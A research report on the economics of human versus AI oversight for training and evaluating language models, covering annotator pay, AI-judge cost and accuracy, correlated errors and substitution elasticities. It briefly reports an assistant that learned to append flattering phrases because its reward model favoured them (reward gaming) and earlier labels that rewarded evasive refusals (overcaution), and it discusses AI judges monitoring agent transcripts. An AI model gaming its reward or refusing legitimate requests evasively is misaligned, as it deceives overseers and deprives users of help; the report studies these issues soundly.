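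Professionals who have lost their usual work will accept lower pay. Futurism recounts that a PhD graduate living on food stamps told the journalist Karen Hao about applying for a $55-an-hour role at Mercor, which paid far more than working as a cashier and substitute teacher. The screenwriter who wrote *I Work in Hollywood* read in a comment in a Facebook group full of unemployed colleagues that Mercor paid writers $150 an hour. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

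Vendors have had plenty of such people to recruit because of the job market. On Handshake, a jobs site for people early in their careers, postings in August 2025 were down more than 16% from the previous year, while applications per job were up 26%.

AI caused some of this displacement. Katya lost work to ChatGPT, and a television writer told Dzieza that a production company had dropped the writer from a long-running job and then begun drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Better models may therefore make expert oversight cheaper by reducing what experts can earn elsewhere. These are individual cases, however, and cannot show how much AI has lowered pay.

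Pay also varies with location. Cunningham gives a range from $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines to $100 for US physicians. Across all countries, the highest-paying platform for law, medicine and finance advertised 25 times as much as the lowest, and the gap fell to 12.5 times for roles open to US residents. But for the typical kind of work, the gap between platforms was 3.8 times across all countries and 4.35 times for roles open to US residents, so location cannot be the main reason platforms pay such different rates. Some of the remaining gap exists because AITraining.jobs uses broad categories, which group doctors with nurses and lawyers with accountants.

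Workers' weak bargaining position may explain more of it. Dozens of platforms supply only a few very large customers, and Mercor's head of product said in June 2025 that the company worked with six of the seven biggest US technology companies. Economists call a market a monopsony when a buyer is large enough to hold down the price it pays. When Meta's project ended, thousands of people lost their work on it in the same week. Some wanted to boycott the replacement, but one contractor told Business Insider that they could not afford to.

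Secrecy also makes it hard for workers to compare offers. Their contracts forbid them to reveal who the client is, even to colleagues, and many never find out themselves. One would expect wide differences in pay for similar work under these conditions, but the differences do not show how much power the buyers have. Workers also may not benefit when a vendor succeeds. Perrigo (2025) concluded in *Meta's $15 Billion Scale Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind* that the workers on whom Scale AI had built its business were unlikely to benefit from Meta's multibillion-dollar investment in the company.

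### Unpaid hours and cancelled projects

Contractors earn less than the advertised rate when some of their hours are unpaid. Monitoring software records the time Mercor's contractors work to the second, and those who exceed the limit for a task risk losing their place on the project. The television writer therefore switched off the timer while reading instructions and after running over the limit. Someone who spends five hours on a task but records only the permitted three and a half earns 70% of the advertised rate for each hour worked.

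Work can also stop without warning. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and managers cancelled it a few days later. Another screenwriter spent five weeks hearing that a paused project was about to restart. The $45 an hour that first attracted Katya is not comparable to the same wage in a steady job, because time spent waiting for work reduces monthly earnings.

Time pressure on contractors also affects the developer. Vendors sell human expertise, so they ban contractors from using AI and argue that monitoring software is necessary to prevent cheating. But after Mercor shortened the time for each task, the retail expert switched off the software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write questions that the chatbots could not answer. The developer would have paid less for each task, but some of the expertise it bought came from chatbots.

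Lawsuits in the US could raise the price of oversight labour even if advertised rates stay the same. Platforms treat many of these workers as independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage. If workers won a misclassification suit, in which they argue that the law should treat them as employees, vendors could owe them for some of the time that is now unpaid.

### What a wage index would need

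No one appears to publish a wage index that separates changes in price from changes in the work. Zhu's method for token prices could be adapted to build one:

log(hourly pay) = α + β × characteristics + δ_t

The characteristics would include the worker's qualifications, field and country, and the difficulty of the task. δ_t would then track monthly changes in pay for the same kind of work, so a shift from hiring generalists to hiring lawyers would not count as a price increase.

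The index would need records of workers' actual pay, weighted by hours worked and including unpaid hours. To measure what the developer pays, it would also need records of what the vendor charged. A quality measure, such as how often senior experts uphold a worker's judgements, would help show whether a shorter time limit had made oversight cheaper or just worse.

Each existing source lacks some of this. AITraining.jobs recalculates its rates daily for 73 kinds of work, fields and languages, but it counts listings, not hours. The staffing firm HireArt has published two rounds of pay data, beginning with *What We Learned from Our AI Compensation Survey* (2025). Each round combines more than 150 data points from workers, job postings and the firm's own records, so differences between the 2025 and 2026 figures could simply reflect different jobs in the sample. Deel may be in the best position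 to build an index, because it has pay data for tens of thousands of trainers in many countries. The figures Cunningham presents cover only one point in time.

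## What does an AI judgement cost beside a human one, and is it as good?

In 2023, an AI judgement cost roughly a tenth as much as a human one on simple comparisons, and training on either kind produced about equally good models. On expert work, the gaps in price and quality are both much wider. In an August 2026 test, the best model's judgements matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers' judgements matched them about 77% of the time on the same questions. Buying more AI judgements makes up for the lower quality only if the AI's mistakes are independent, and they often aren't.

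### Sixteen principles in place of crowdworkers

Anthropic made the first attempt to train an assistant with AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make the assistant harmless without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model trained on human labels solely for helpfulness. The model answered prompts that crowdworkers had earlier written to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it, repeating both steps several times.

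The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which was less harmful, using one of 16 principles drawn at random for each pair. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, and people supplied 135,296 on helpfulness, or 43% of the total. One reward model learned from both sets. In direct comparisons, crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities.

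Part of that advantage probably came from a change of instructions. When Anthropic collected its human labels on harmlessness, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". By the time of the test, it was telling workers to prefer answers that explained the objection, so the earlier labels reflected a standard it no longer used.

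The price of a label doesn't include the cost of relabelling when a developer changes its mind about good behaviour. The developer has to buy new labels if it uses human labellers, but with an AI judge it can edit the principles and run the judge again.

### Six cents against 67

Bai and colleagues used both kinds of label in one reward model, so their experiment could not show whether AI labels would be good enough on their own. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained the smallest version of PaLM 2 on three tasks, once with existing human labels and once with labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. Human raters then judged the outputs against those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

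| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The 12-point lead on harmlessness was statistically significant, but the differences on summaries and helpful replies were not. Raters who saw both models' summaries side by side preferred each model's summary half the time.

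The researchers estimated the cost of a label from list prices:

AI label = 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

human label = 304 words × $0.11 / 50 words ≈ $0.67

The AI judge processed a prompt of 830 tokens and generated 61 tokens of reasoning twice per pair, once in each order. The AI price is based on OpenAI's price for GPT-4, although a PaLM model did the judging. The human price is what Google Cloud charged for classifying a text of the same length. Neither price includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI judge.

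In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, two of the strongest models on sale, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6 Astra*. At those prices the same AI label would cost 2.3 cents. If the judge wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the label would cost 52 cents, nearly as much as the 67 cents for a human label. The human price has probably changed less. At the $16 an hour that Mercor offered for rating Meta's model outputs, 67 cents buys two and a half minutes, about enough to read 304 words and choose. The human label would therefore cost 1.3 to 30 times as much as the AI one, depending mostly on how long the judge reasons.

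PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on summaries 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73–77% agreement between people, but they tested the model only on examples where the human annotator felt confident, which made the test easier.

It is also unclear how much label accuracy matters for the finished model. When the researchers used a much smaller judge, which agreed with people only 63% of the time, raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for the large judge. But in another experiment, a better prompt raised agreement from 76% to 78%, and raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to the other model's 59% of the time. Each experiment compared only two models, too few to settle the question.

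The price gap was larger on a simpler job. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT cost less than 0.3 cents per label, about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price, and was about 25 percentage points more accurate. The study measured accuracy as agreement with political science students whom the researchers had trained, using only texts on which two students agreed. Because the students' labels were the standard, the study could not show that ChatGPT was better than careful human annotators.

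ChatGPT was also very consistent. With randomness set low, two of its runs gave the same label 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained students and 56% for two crowdworkers. Despite this consistency, it was right only 59% of the time when deciding whether tweets from January 2023 were about content moderation, and it had particular trouble with tweets about the suspension of specific users.

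### Judging answers or writing them

Even a cheap AI judgement is poor value if the same model could help more in another way. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer with access to GPT-4 should use it to judge answers or to write them. In much of the open research at the time, the older GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. Adding the GPT-4 feedback raised the win rate against a reference model by more than ten percentage points for most of the base models they tried.

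However, models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better without any feedback. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged, the judging added little or nothing. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a better model to judge than to write the demonstrations. GPT-4 also scored the final test, which should have favoured the models trained on its judgements. This makes the result more convincing than it would be with a neutral scorer.

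Sharma and colleagues point out that an AI comparison may cost more than an AI answer, because the judge has to read two answers. For people, a comparison costs less than an answer, since choosing takes less effort than writing. At the 2026 prices above, whether the AI comparison costs more depends on how much the judge writes. Comparing two 500-token answers costs about 1.1 cents if the judge only names the winner, while writing one costs about 2.6 cents. If the judge also writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the comparison costs more than the answer.

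Training by imitation requires a better model to imitate, which the developer of the best model doesn't have. In an illustrative simulation by Sharma and colleagues, the teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile of all possible answers, and imitation brings the student to about that level. Feedback can improve the student further, but only if some of its own attempts are already better than the teacher's. A leading developer therefore has more reason to pay for judgements than the open projects in this study had, and it needs them on work that no existing model does well.

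### Judging expert work

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a task that experts also find difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals.

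Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests. Accuracy also cost more, since Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest level of reasoning effort and needed the highest to reach 60%. Ninety-two pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

The 77% for people is the estimated rate at which other researchers agreed with the labeller, the person whose preference became the label, without having discussed the proposals with them. (Among the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, the rate was 83%.) But the benchmark keeps only pairs on which the labeller felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53%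 of the time, so one expert's first opinion on an ordinary pair was hardly better than chance at predicting another's. A developer that bought one such opinion per pair would have got very little for its money.

The researchers and Fable 5 might both have done better with more resources. A reader of *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web.

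### How many poor judgements equal a good one

The number of cheap judgements a developer needs to match one expensive judgement is a more informative measure than the price per correct judgement. The latter is the price of a judgement divided by its accuracy, and it makes inaccurate judges look like better value than they are. For example, a coin toss costs nothing and picks the better of two proposals half the time, so its correct judgements are free, but they are useless because nobody can tell which ones are correct.

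Suppose that each cheap judgement is right with probability p, that the errors are independent, and that the developer goes with the majority of n votes, where n is odd. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. The number of votes rises steeply as the judge gets closer to guessing:

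| Accuracy of one cheap judgement | Votes to match a 77% judge | Votes to match a 90% judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% | 1 | 5 |
| 70% | 3 | 9 |
| 60% | 13 | 41 |
| 55% | 55 | about 165 |

If Fable 5 reads 2,000 tokens and writes 5,000 for each judgement, a judgement costs 27 cents at the September prices. Baig and colleagues say only that they paid professional rates, so this estimate uses the median advertised rate for mathematics and science, $90 an hour. If a researcher spends 20 minutes on a pair, the human judgement costs $30, or 111 times as much as the AI one. With the figures from TASTE, 13 AI judgements at 60% would match one human judgement at 77% if the AI's errors were independent. Those 13 judgements would cost $3.51, so the human judgement would still cost 8.5 times as much.

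### When the mistakes repeat

Thirteen runs of the same model on the same pair may all be wrong for the same reason, so they don't count as thirteen independent opinions. If a judge is right less than half the time on some kind of question, a majority vote makes it less accurate on those questions. As the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which a single vote is more likely right than wrong.

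Fable 5 seems to have had such a weakness on pairs where both proposals answered the same motivating question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 with a shared question, if both figures come from the same runs. More votes would have made it more reliably wrong about those 18. Baig and colleagues had told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. The question seemed to drive 42% of the models' justifications on pairs with a shared question, against 5% on the rest. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the shared-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

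Even mild correlation limits what a developer gains from repetition. If the errors of any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.2 this never exceeds 5, however large n becomes. Five independent votes at 60% give a majority that is right 68% of the time, so a developer could not reach 77% with this judge at any price.

Experiments with repeated votes have been discouraging. Lee and colleagues had their judge reason through each pair of summaries 16 times, with some randomness, and averaged the results. Agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%. The randomness may have made the reasoning worse, so correlated errors may not be the only cause. In a related result cited by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Brown and colleagues found that when no program can check the answers, taking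 the majority answer or letting a reward model choose one stops helping after several hundred samples.

Developers can correct a systematic error they know about, such as the tendency of many AI judges to favour an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position 18% of the time, nearly always the first. The smallest PaLM model did so 56% of the time, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging over both orders removes much of this bias but doubles the price of a label. Newer models still have the bias. In TASTE, reversing the order changed the probability a model gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points.

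Unnoticed errors are more serious because training spreads them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that a model does. Collecting more AI labels gives a better estimate of the model's preferences, not people's. Bai and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained their assistant for too long. It began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts, presumably because the reward model scored them highly.

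Human labels have systematic errors too. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, preferred evasive replies. But people and models often make different mistakes, which is one reason developers mix human and AI labels.

### The cost of checking the judge

A developer can find out how good an AI judge is only by comparing it with something better, which usually means paying people. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models for robots and other physical systems respond to risk, used 800 expert scores to choose and validate its judge. Two experts separately scored the same 400 model responses and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-5 came closest to their consensus.

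The sample had almost equal numbers of passes and failures, which matters because simple agreement can be misleading. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge matched the author's labels for safety risk on 72% of 54 outputs. Answering "no risk" every time would have matched 80%, and of the 11 outputs that the author considered risky, the judge identified none. The judge was a small model that graded some of its own outputs, so this says little about the best judges. But the same trap exists wherever failures are rare. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

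κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the judge agrees with people no more often than it would by chance, given how often each uses each label, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

Precision is expensive. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on a model's TASTE score is about 10 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many pairs, or about 370. The researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing 135 proposals to get 92 usable pairs, so each usable pair took about an hour. At $90 an hour, 370 pairs would cost about $32,600. The full price of an AI judgement is then

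price per judgement + cost of checking / number of judgements

The check adds $3.26 to each 27-cent judgement if the developer uses the judge 10,000 times, but only 3 cents if the developer uses it a million times. AI feedback is therefore cheapest when a developer needs the same kind of judgement many times, and it may save little on small or unusual jobs.

The check also goes out of date, because training changes the model and its answers drift away from the ones on which people tested the judge. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem with reward models, which become "stale" unless the developer retrains them on newer answers.

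How good an AI judge looks can depend on how the developer collects the human labels it is checked against. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scoring each answer separately with choosing the better of two. The scores contradicted the choice in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI judges.

### Long transcripts and whole tasks

A person can read the texts in these examples in minutes. AI agents produce much longer records of their actions, which a person or a model has to read to judge whether an agent behaved well. Suppose a transcript runs to 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. A model priced at $10 per million input tokens reads it for $1. A person reading 250 words a minute needs five hours, which costs $250 at $50 an hour, the median rate in advertisements for AI training work.

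At these prices, no developer could afford to have people read most of its transcripts, but having an AI read them is also expensive at scale. Having an AI read a million such transcripts once would cost $1 million, more than a third of the $2.75 million it cost to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. A judge that follows an agent as it works costs far more. If the agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens and the judge rereads everything after each step, the judge reads about 5 million tokens, which costs $50 per transcript unless the provider discounts text the model has already read. Developers therefore have a reason to use weaker judges or check only a sample of transcripts, even when they use no human reviewers.

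In comparisons on whole tasks, AI usually costs far less than a person. METR describes one measure, cost-of-pass, which divides the price of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a success costs $4 on average. In calculations from METR's public data, mostly on software tasks, a successful AI attempt costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost for tasks near the limit of each model's ability. The ratio has not risen as models have taken on longer tasks.

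That 3% covers only the model's tokens, and only on attempts that succeeded. Cost-of-pass does count failures, but it assumes that someone can tell the successes from the failures for free. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, comes closer to what an employer would pay, because its cost measures include an expert's review and the human labour of redoing failed work. In simplified form:

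cost per finished task = model + review + (share of attempts that fail × cost of a person doing the task)

A task that takes a person two hours at $50 an hour costs $100. A model's attempt at 3% of that cost is $3, and 20 minutes of review by an expert at the same hourly rate adds about $17. If half the attempts fail and a person has to redo them, that adds an average of $50 per task. The total is then $70, which saves 30% instead of 97%. If every attempt succeeded, the total would be $20, of which $17 would pay for the review.

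## How should a change in relative price alter the amount of oversight bought?

When human judgement becomes more expensive relative to compute, a developer that wants the most for its money should buy less of it for each unit of compute. How much less depends on how well compute can replace it. If compute is a poor replacement, the developer will cut human work only a little and spend a larger share of its budget on people. If compute is a good replacement, both the amount of human work and its share of the budget will fall sharply. When AI judges become cheaper, a developer may buy more human work if the lower cost of oversight makes it want much more oversight.

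### The last dollar on each input

Suppose a developer improves an assistant using two inputs: H hours of human judgement at price p_H and M units of machine input at price p_M. The machine input could be GPU-hours or AI judgements. If another $1,000 of human judgement would improve the assistant more than another $1,000 of machine input, the developer should move money from machines to people. As it does so, each further hour of judgement helps a little less, and each unit of machine input that it gives up is a bigger loss. It should stop when the last dollar on each adds the same amount:

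(gain from one more unit of H) / p_H = (gain from one more unit of M) / p_M

To turn this rule into quantities, economists need a production function, which is a formula for how much the inputs produce together. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

Q = [a × H^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × M^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Q is the result, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on human judgement. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes H^a × M^(1 − a).) With this function, the gain from one more unit of H divided by the gain from one more unit of M is (a/(1 − a)) × (M/H)^(1/σ). The stopping rule makes that equal to p_H/p_M, which gives

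H/M = [(a/(1 − a)) × (p_M/p_H)]^σ

Multiplying both sides by p_H/p_M gives the ratio of spending:

spending ratio = (a/(1 − a))^σ × (p_H/p_M)^(1 − σ)

A small spending ratio means that a little more oversight would add little, but the developer may still be unable to do without oversight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles the result, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in the result from 1% more of that input. A developer that spends 3% of its budget on oversight labour is therefore acting as if, perhaps wrongly, 1% more of it would improve the result by 0.03%.

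### A fourfold rise in the relative price

If human judgement becomes four times as expensive relative to the machine input, the two formulas give these results:

| Elasticity σ | Human work per unit of machine input | Spending on people relative to machines |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Four times as high |
| 0.5 | Half | Twice as high |
| 1 | A quarter | Unchanged |
| 2 | A sixteenth | A quarter |

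Economists usually call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses translation software that replaces human translators at public events as an example of easy substitution, and AI-written newsletters that still need a human fact-checker as an example of an elasticity of 1.

The choice of price measure matters as much as the elasticity. If pay stays the same and the price of AI judgements falls by 40% in a year, Zhu's estimate for models of constant capability, the ratio of human to AI judgements should fall by 23% at σ = 0.5 and by 64% at σ = 2. If the price instead falls to a thirteenth of its level, as Epoch AI estimated for the cost of completing a task, the ratio should fall by 72% at σ = 0.5 and by more than 99% at σ = 2.

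Better AI judges can also reduce a, the weight on human judgement. In its account of AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which gives more AI work per unit of compute, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The two would affect spending differently. Suppose σ is 0.5 and human work per AI judgement halves. The ratio of human to AI spending doubles if this happened because AI judgements became four times cheaper, but halves if it happened because the judges became more capable at the same price.

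### Two choices, one inside the other

So far M has stood for any machine input, but developers use compute both to judge answers and to train models. A more realistic calculation separates these uses into two levels. At the inner level, the developer produces oversight from people and AI judges, with elasticity σ_in. At the outer level, it combines that oversight with training compute, with elasticity σ_out. Economists often nest choices like this; for example, *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) combines AI and workers at the inner level and adds ordinary capital at the outer level.

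The inner elasticity is probably high for simple comparisons, where Lee and colleagues found that training on AI labels worked about as well as training on human ones. The outer elasticity is probably low. Longer training makes a model more capable, but without any judgements the developer still cannot know which of two behaviours people prefer.

A fall in the price of AI judging has two effects on human work. Let s be the share of oversight spending that goes to AI judges. If their price falls by 1%, oversight as a whole becomes s% cheaper. For any given amount of oversight, the developer replaces some people with AI judges and needs about s × σ_in% less human work. This is the substitution effect. But because oversight is cheaper, the developer also wants more of it. If its demand for oversight rises by ε% for each 1% fall in price, this scale effect adds s × ε% to human work. The net result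 is

percentage fall in human work ≈ s × (σ_in − ε) × percentage fall in the price of AI judging

Cheaper AI judging therefore cuts human work only if σ_in is greater than ε. If a developer splits its oversight spending equally between people and AI judges, σ_in is 2, and the price of AI judging halves, oversight as a whole becomes a third cheaper.

| Elasticity of demand for oversight, ε | Total oversight | Human work | AI judgements |
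|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | +22% | −46% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | +50% | −33% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | +125% | Unchanged | 4 times |
| 3 | +238% | +50% | 6 times |

Human work per AI judgement falls to a quarter in every row. The difference is in how much more oversight the developer wants.

The scale effect could outweigh the substitution effect. Suppose a developer's agents produce a million transcripts a month, and its staff read 1,000 of them without an AI judge. Once an AI judge becomes cheap enough, the developer has it read 200,000. The judge flags 1% as suspicious, and staff read all 2,000 of those, twice as many transcripts as before, even though the AI does all of the first reading. *Helping People Choose Careers* gives two conditions for this kind of increase: demand must grow as the task becomes cheaper, and human skill must remain a necessary complement.

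How large ε is depends mostly on the outer choice. If the developer has a fixed budget for oversight and training compute together, and k is the share that goes to oversight, then

ε = (1 − k) × σ_out + k

With k at 5% and σ_out at 0.5, ε is about 0.53. Under these assumptions, cheaper AI judging reduces human work unless people and AI judges are hard to replace with each other. The usual dividing line of 1 between substitutes and complements applies only when ε is 1, meaning total spending on oversight stays the same.

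People and AI judges may be hard to substitute for each other when people write the grading criteria and models apply them. If σ_in is 0.5 for such work, cheaper AI judging would leave the amount of criteria-writing by experts almost unchanged, though it could eliminate much of the human work of comparing answers. Research summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found a similar pattern with earlier technology, where educated workers were strong complements to sophisticated equipment and less-educated workers were often substitutes for it.

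Cheaper training compute works in the opposite direction from cheaper AI judging. With the same 5% share and outer elasticity of 0.5, a fall of a third in the price of training compute would lead the developer to buy 21% more oversight. It can afford a bigger training run for the same money, and the run is worth more with more oversight. (Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL tasks, argues from complements in much the same way.)

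The same chips train models and run AI judges, so the prices of training and AI judging may fall together. If both fall by a third and the developer again starts with equal spending on people and AI judges, human work falls by 13% at σ_in = 2 but rises by 10% at σ_in = 1. A fall in chip prices is therefore not enough to predict whether a developer will buy more or less human oversight.

### When the elasticity is one half

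For one task, measuring how often a model is right, statistics supplies the elasticity. An AI judge marks a large number of answers, and people mark a smaller number to find out how often the judge is wrong. The uncertainty of the corrected result, expressed as a variance, is approximately

variance = A/H + D/M

Here H is the number of human labels and M the number of AI judgements. A and D depend on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. The cheapest way to reach a given precision is

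H/M = √[(A/D) × (p_M/p_H)]

This has the same form as the earlier formula, with σ equal to 0.5. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives it for human labels and AI judgements. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calls it the "Square Root Allocation Law" and applies it to an expensive and a cheap AI judge. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), the rule for how often to consult the more expensive judge also depends on the square root of the price ratio.

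Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time and that an AI judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The developer wants to measure the model's accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points. Using people alone, it needs 400 labels. With the formulas from Choi and colleagues, the cheapest mix depends on the price of an AI judgement:

| Price of an AI judgement, relative to a human label | Human labels | AI judgements |
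|---|---:|---:|
| A hundredth | 333 | about 5,200 |
| A thousandth | 302 | about 15,000 |
| Nothing | 288 | No limit |

When AI judgements become ten times cheaper, the ratio of human to AI judgements falls by more than two thirds, but the number of human labels falls by only 9%. AI judgements already account for a small part of the cost, so making them cheaper saves little. The developer also needs at least 288 human labels, however many AI judgements it buys, because it still has to find out how often the AI judge is wrong. Some minimum number of human labels is needed whenever σ is below 1.

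Many AI judges don't reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, which gave 56 pairings. They used the known answers in place of human labels. An AI judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings, even if its judgements were free. On a similar test with images, none of the pairings would have. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have quadrupled the number of human labels needed. GPT-5.5 was right on most questions, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly every answer.

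In the six successful pairings, the AI judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a certain amount, which ranged from about 9 cents in the best pairing to $21.55 in the worst.

The elasticity is very different if the judges are interchangeable, because a small change in price can move the whole budget from one judge to another. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) considers several AI judges that differ only in price and in how noisy their scores are. The best plan is to spend the whole budget for a question on the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. If one judge costs 1 cent with a variance of 4 and another costs 5 cents with a variance of 1, all the money should go to the first. If the second judge's price falls to 3.9 cents, it should all go to the second.

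Human and AI judgements would behave like this only if the AI's errors were random noise that averaged out, and they often aren't. Angelopoulos and colleagues also find that price hardly matters when the cheap judge's errors are too large compared with the natural variation in the expensive judge's ratings. In that case, the developer should use the expensive judge every time.

These results are about measuring a model, and training one on the same judgements may have a different elasticity.

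### Where the formulas are too simple

The formulas assume that a developer can adjust its purchases smoothly, but setting up an AI judge has a fixed cost. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) includes such costs in a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It estimates that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11% of the labour cost in tasks that the technology could affect, mostly by automating part of a task. That share rises sharply when many firms use the same system and split its cost. A developer with a small or unusual oversight job may likewise keep using people after AI judgements become cheaper, then switch much of the work at once.

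Unlike a GPU-hour, a set of human labels can be reused to train or test several models. If a developer pays $1 million for labels and uses them for four models, the labels cost $250,000 per model. Landesberg and Narayan show that the best mix for testing has twice as many expensive labels per test prompt when the developer compares four models instead of one. But labels become less useful as models change, so the right price per model is somewhere between the full cost and an equal share of it.

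The developer's own demand can also raise the price of experts. Suppose a large developer pays $100 an hour and must raise everyone's rate by 5% to attract 10% more hours. An additional hour then costs about $150, because the higher rate also applies to the hours it was already buying. The developer should use $150 in the formula, not $100, and will buy less oversight than it would if the price stayed at $100. For a rare specialism, a higher rate may not attract many more hours within the time available.

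Hourly prices can mislead a developer that cannot easily see the quality of the work. If the workers whose rate Mercor cut from $21 to $16 had responded by producing 30% fewer useful judgements an hour, each useful judgement would have cost 9% more. A developer looking only at the hourly rate would have bought more human work when it should have bought less. There is no evidence of how quality changed on that project, and the developer may not have known.

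The posted price of compute can also be misleading when chips are scarce. A developer short of chips has a reason to use more human oversight than that price would justify. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out, so a developer could not rent more at the posted price. If the contract price was $2.35 per GPU-hour but another hour would have been worth $5 to a developer, $5 is the right figure for choosing its mix of human work and compute. At σ = 0.5, using $5 instead of $2.35 raises the best ratio of human work to compute by 46%.

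Finally, the calculation includes only what the developer gains and pays, so it leaves out harm that too little oversight causes to other people.

### What researchers have measured

No one appears to have published an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between people and AI judges in training, or between oversight and training compute. The nearest estimate is for labour and compute in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether AI systems that do research could keep speeding up their own development without more chips. If research labour and compute are complements, a shortage of compute would eventually limit that acceleration.

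Taking logarithms of the formula for the best mix gives a straight line:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then tried a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The two versions gave opposite answers:

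| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

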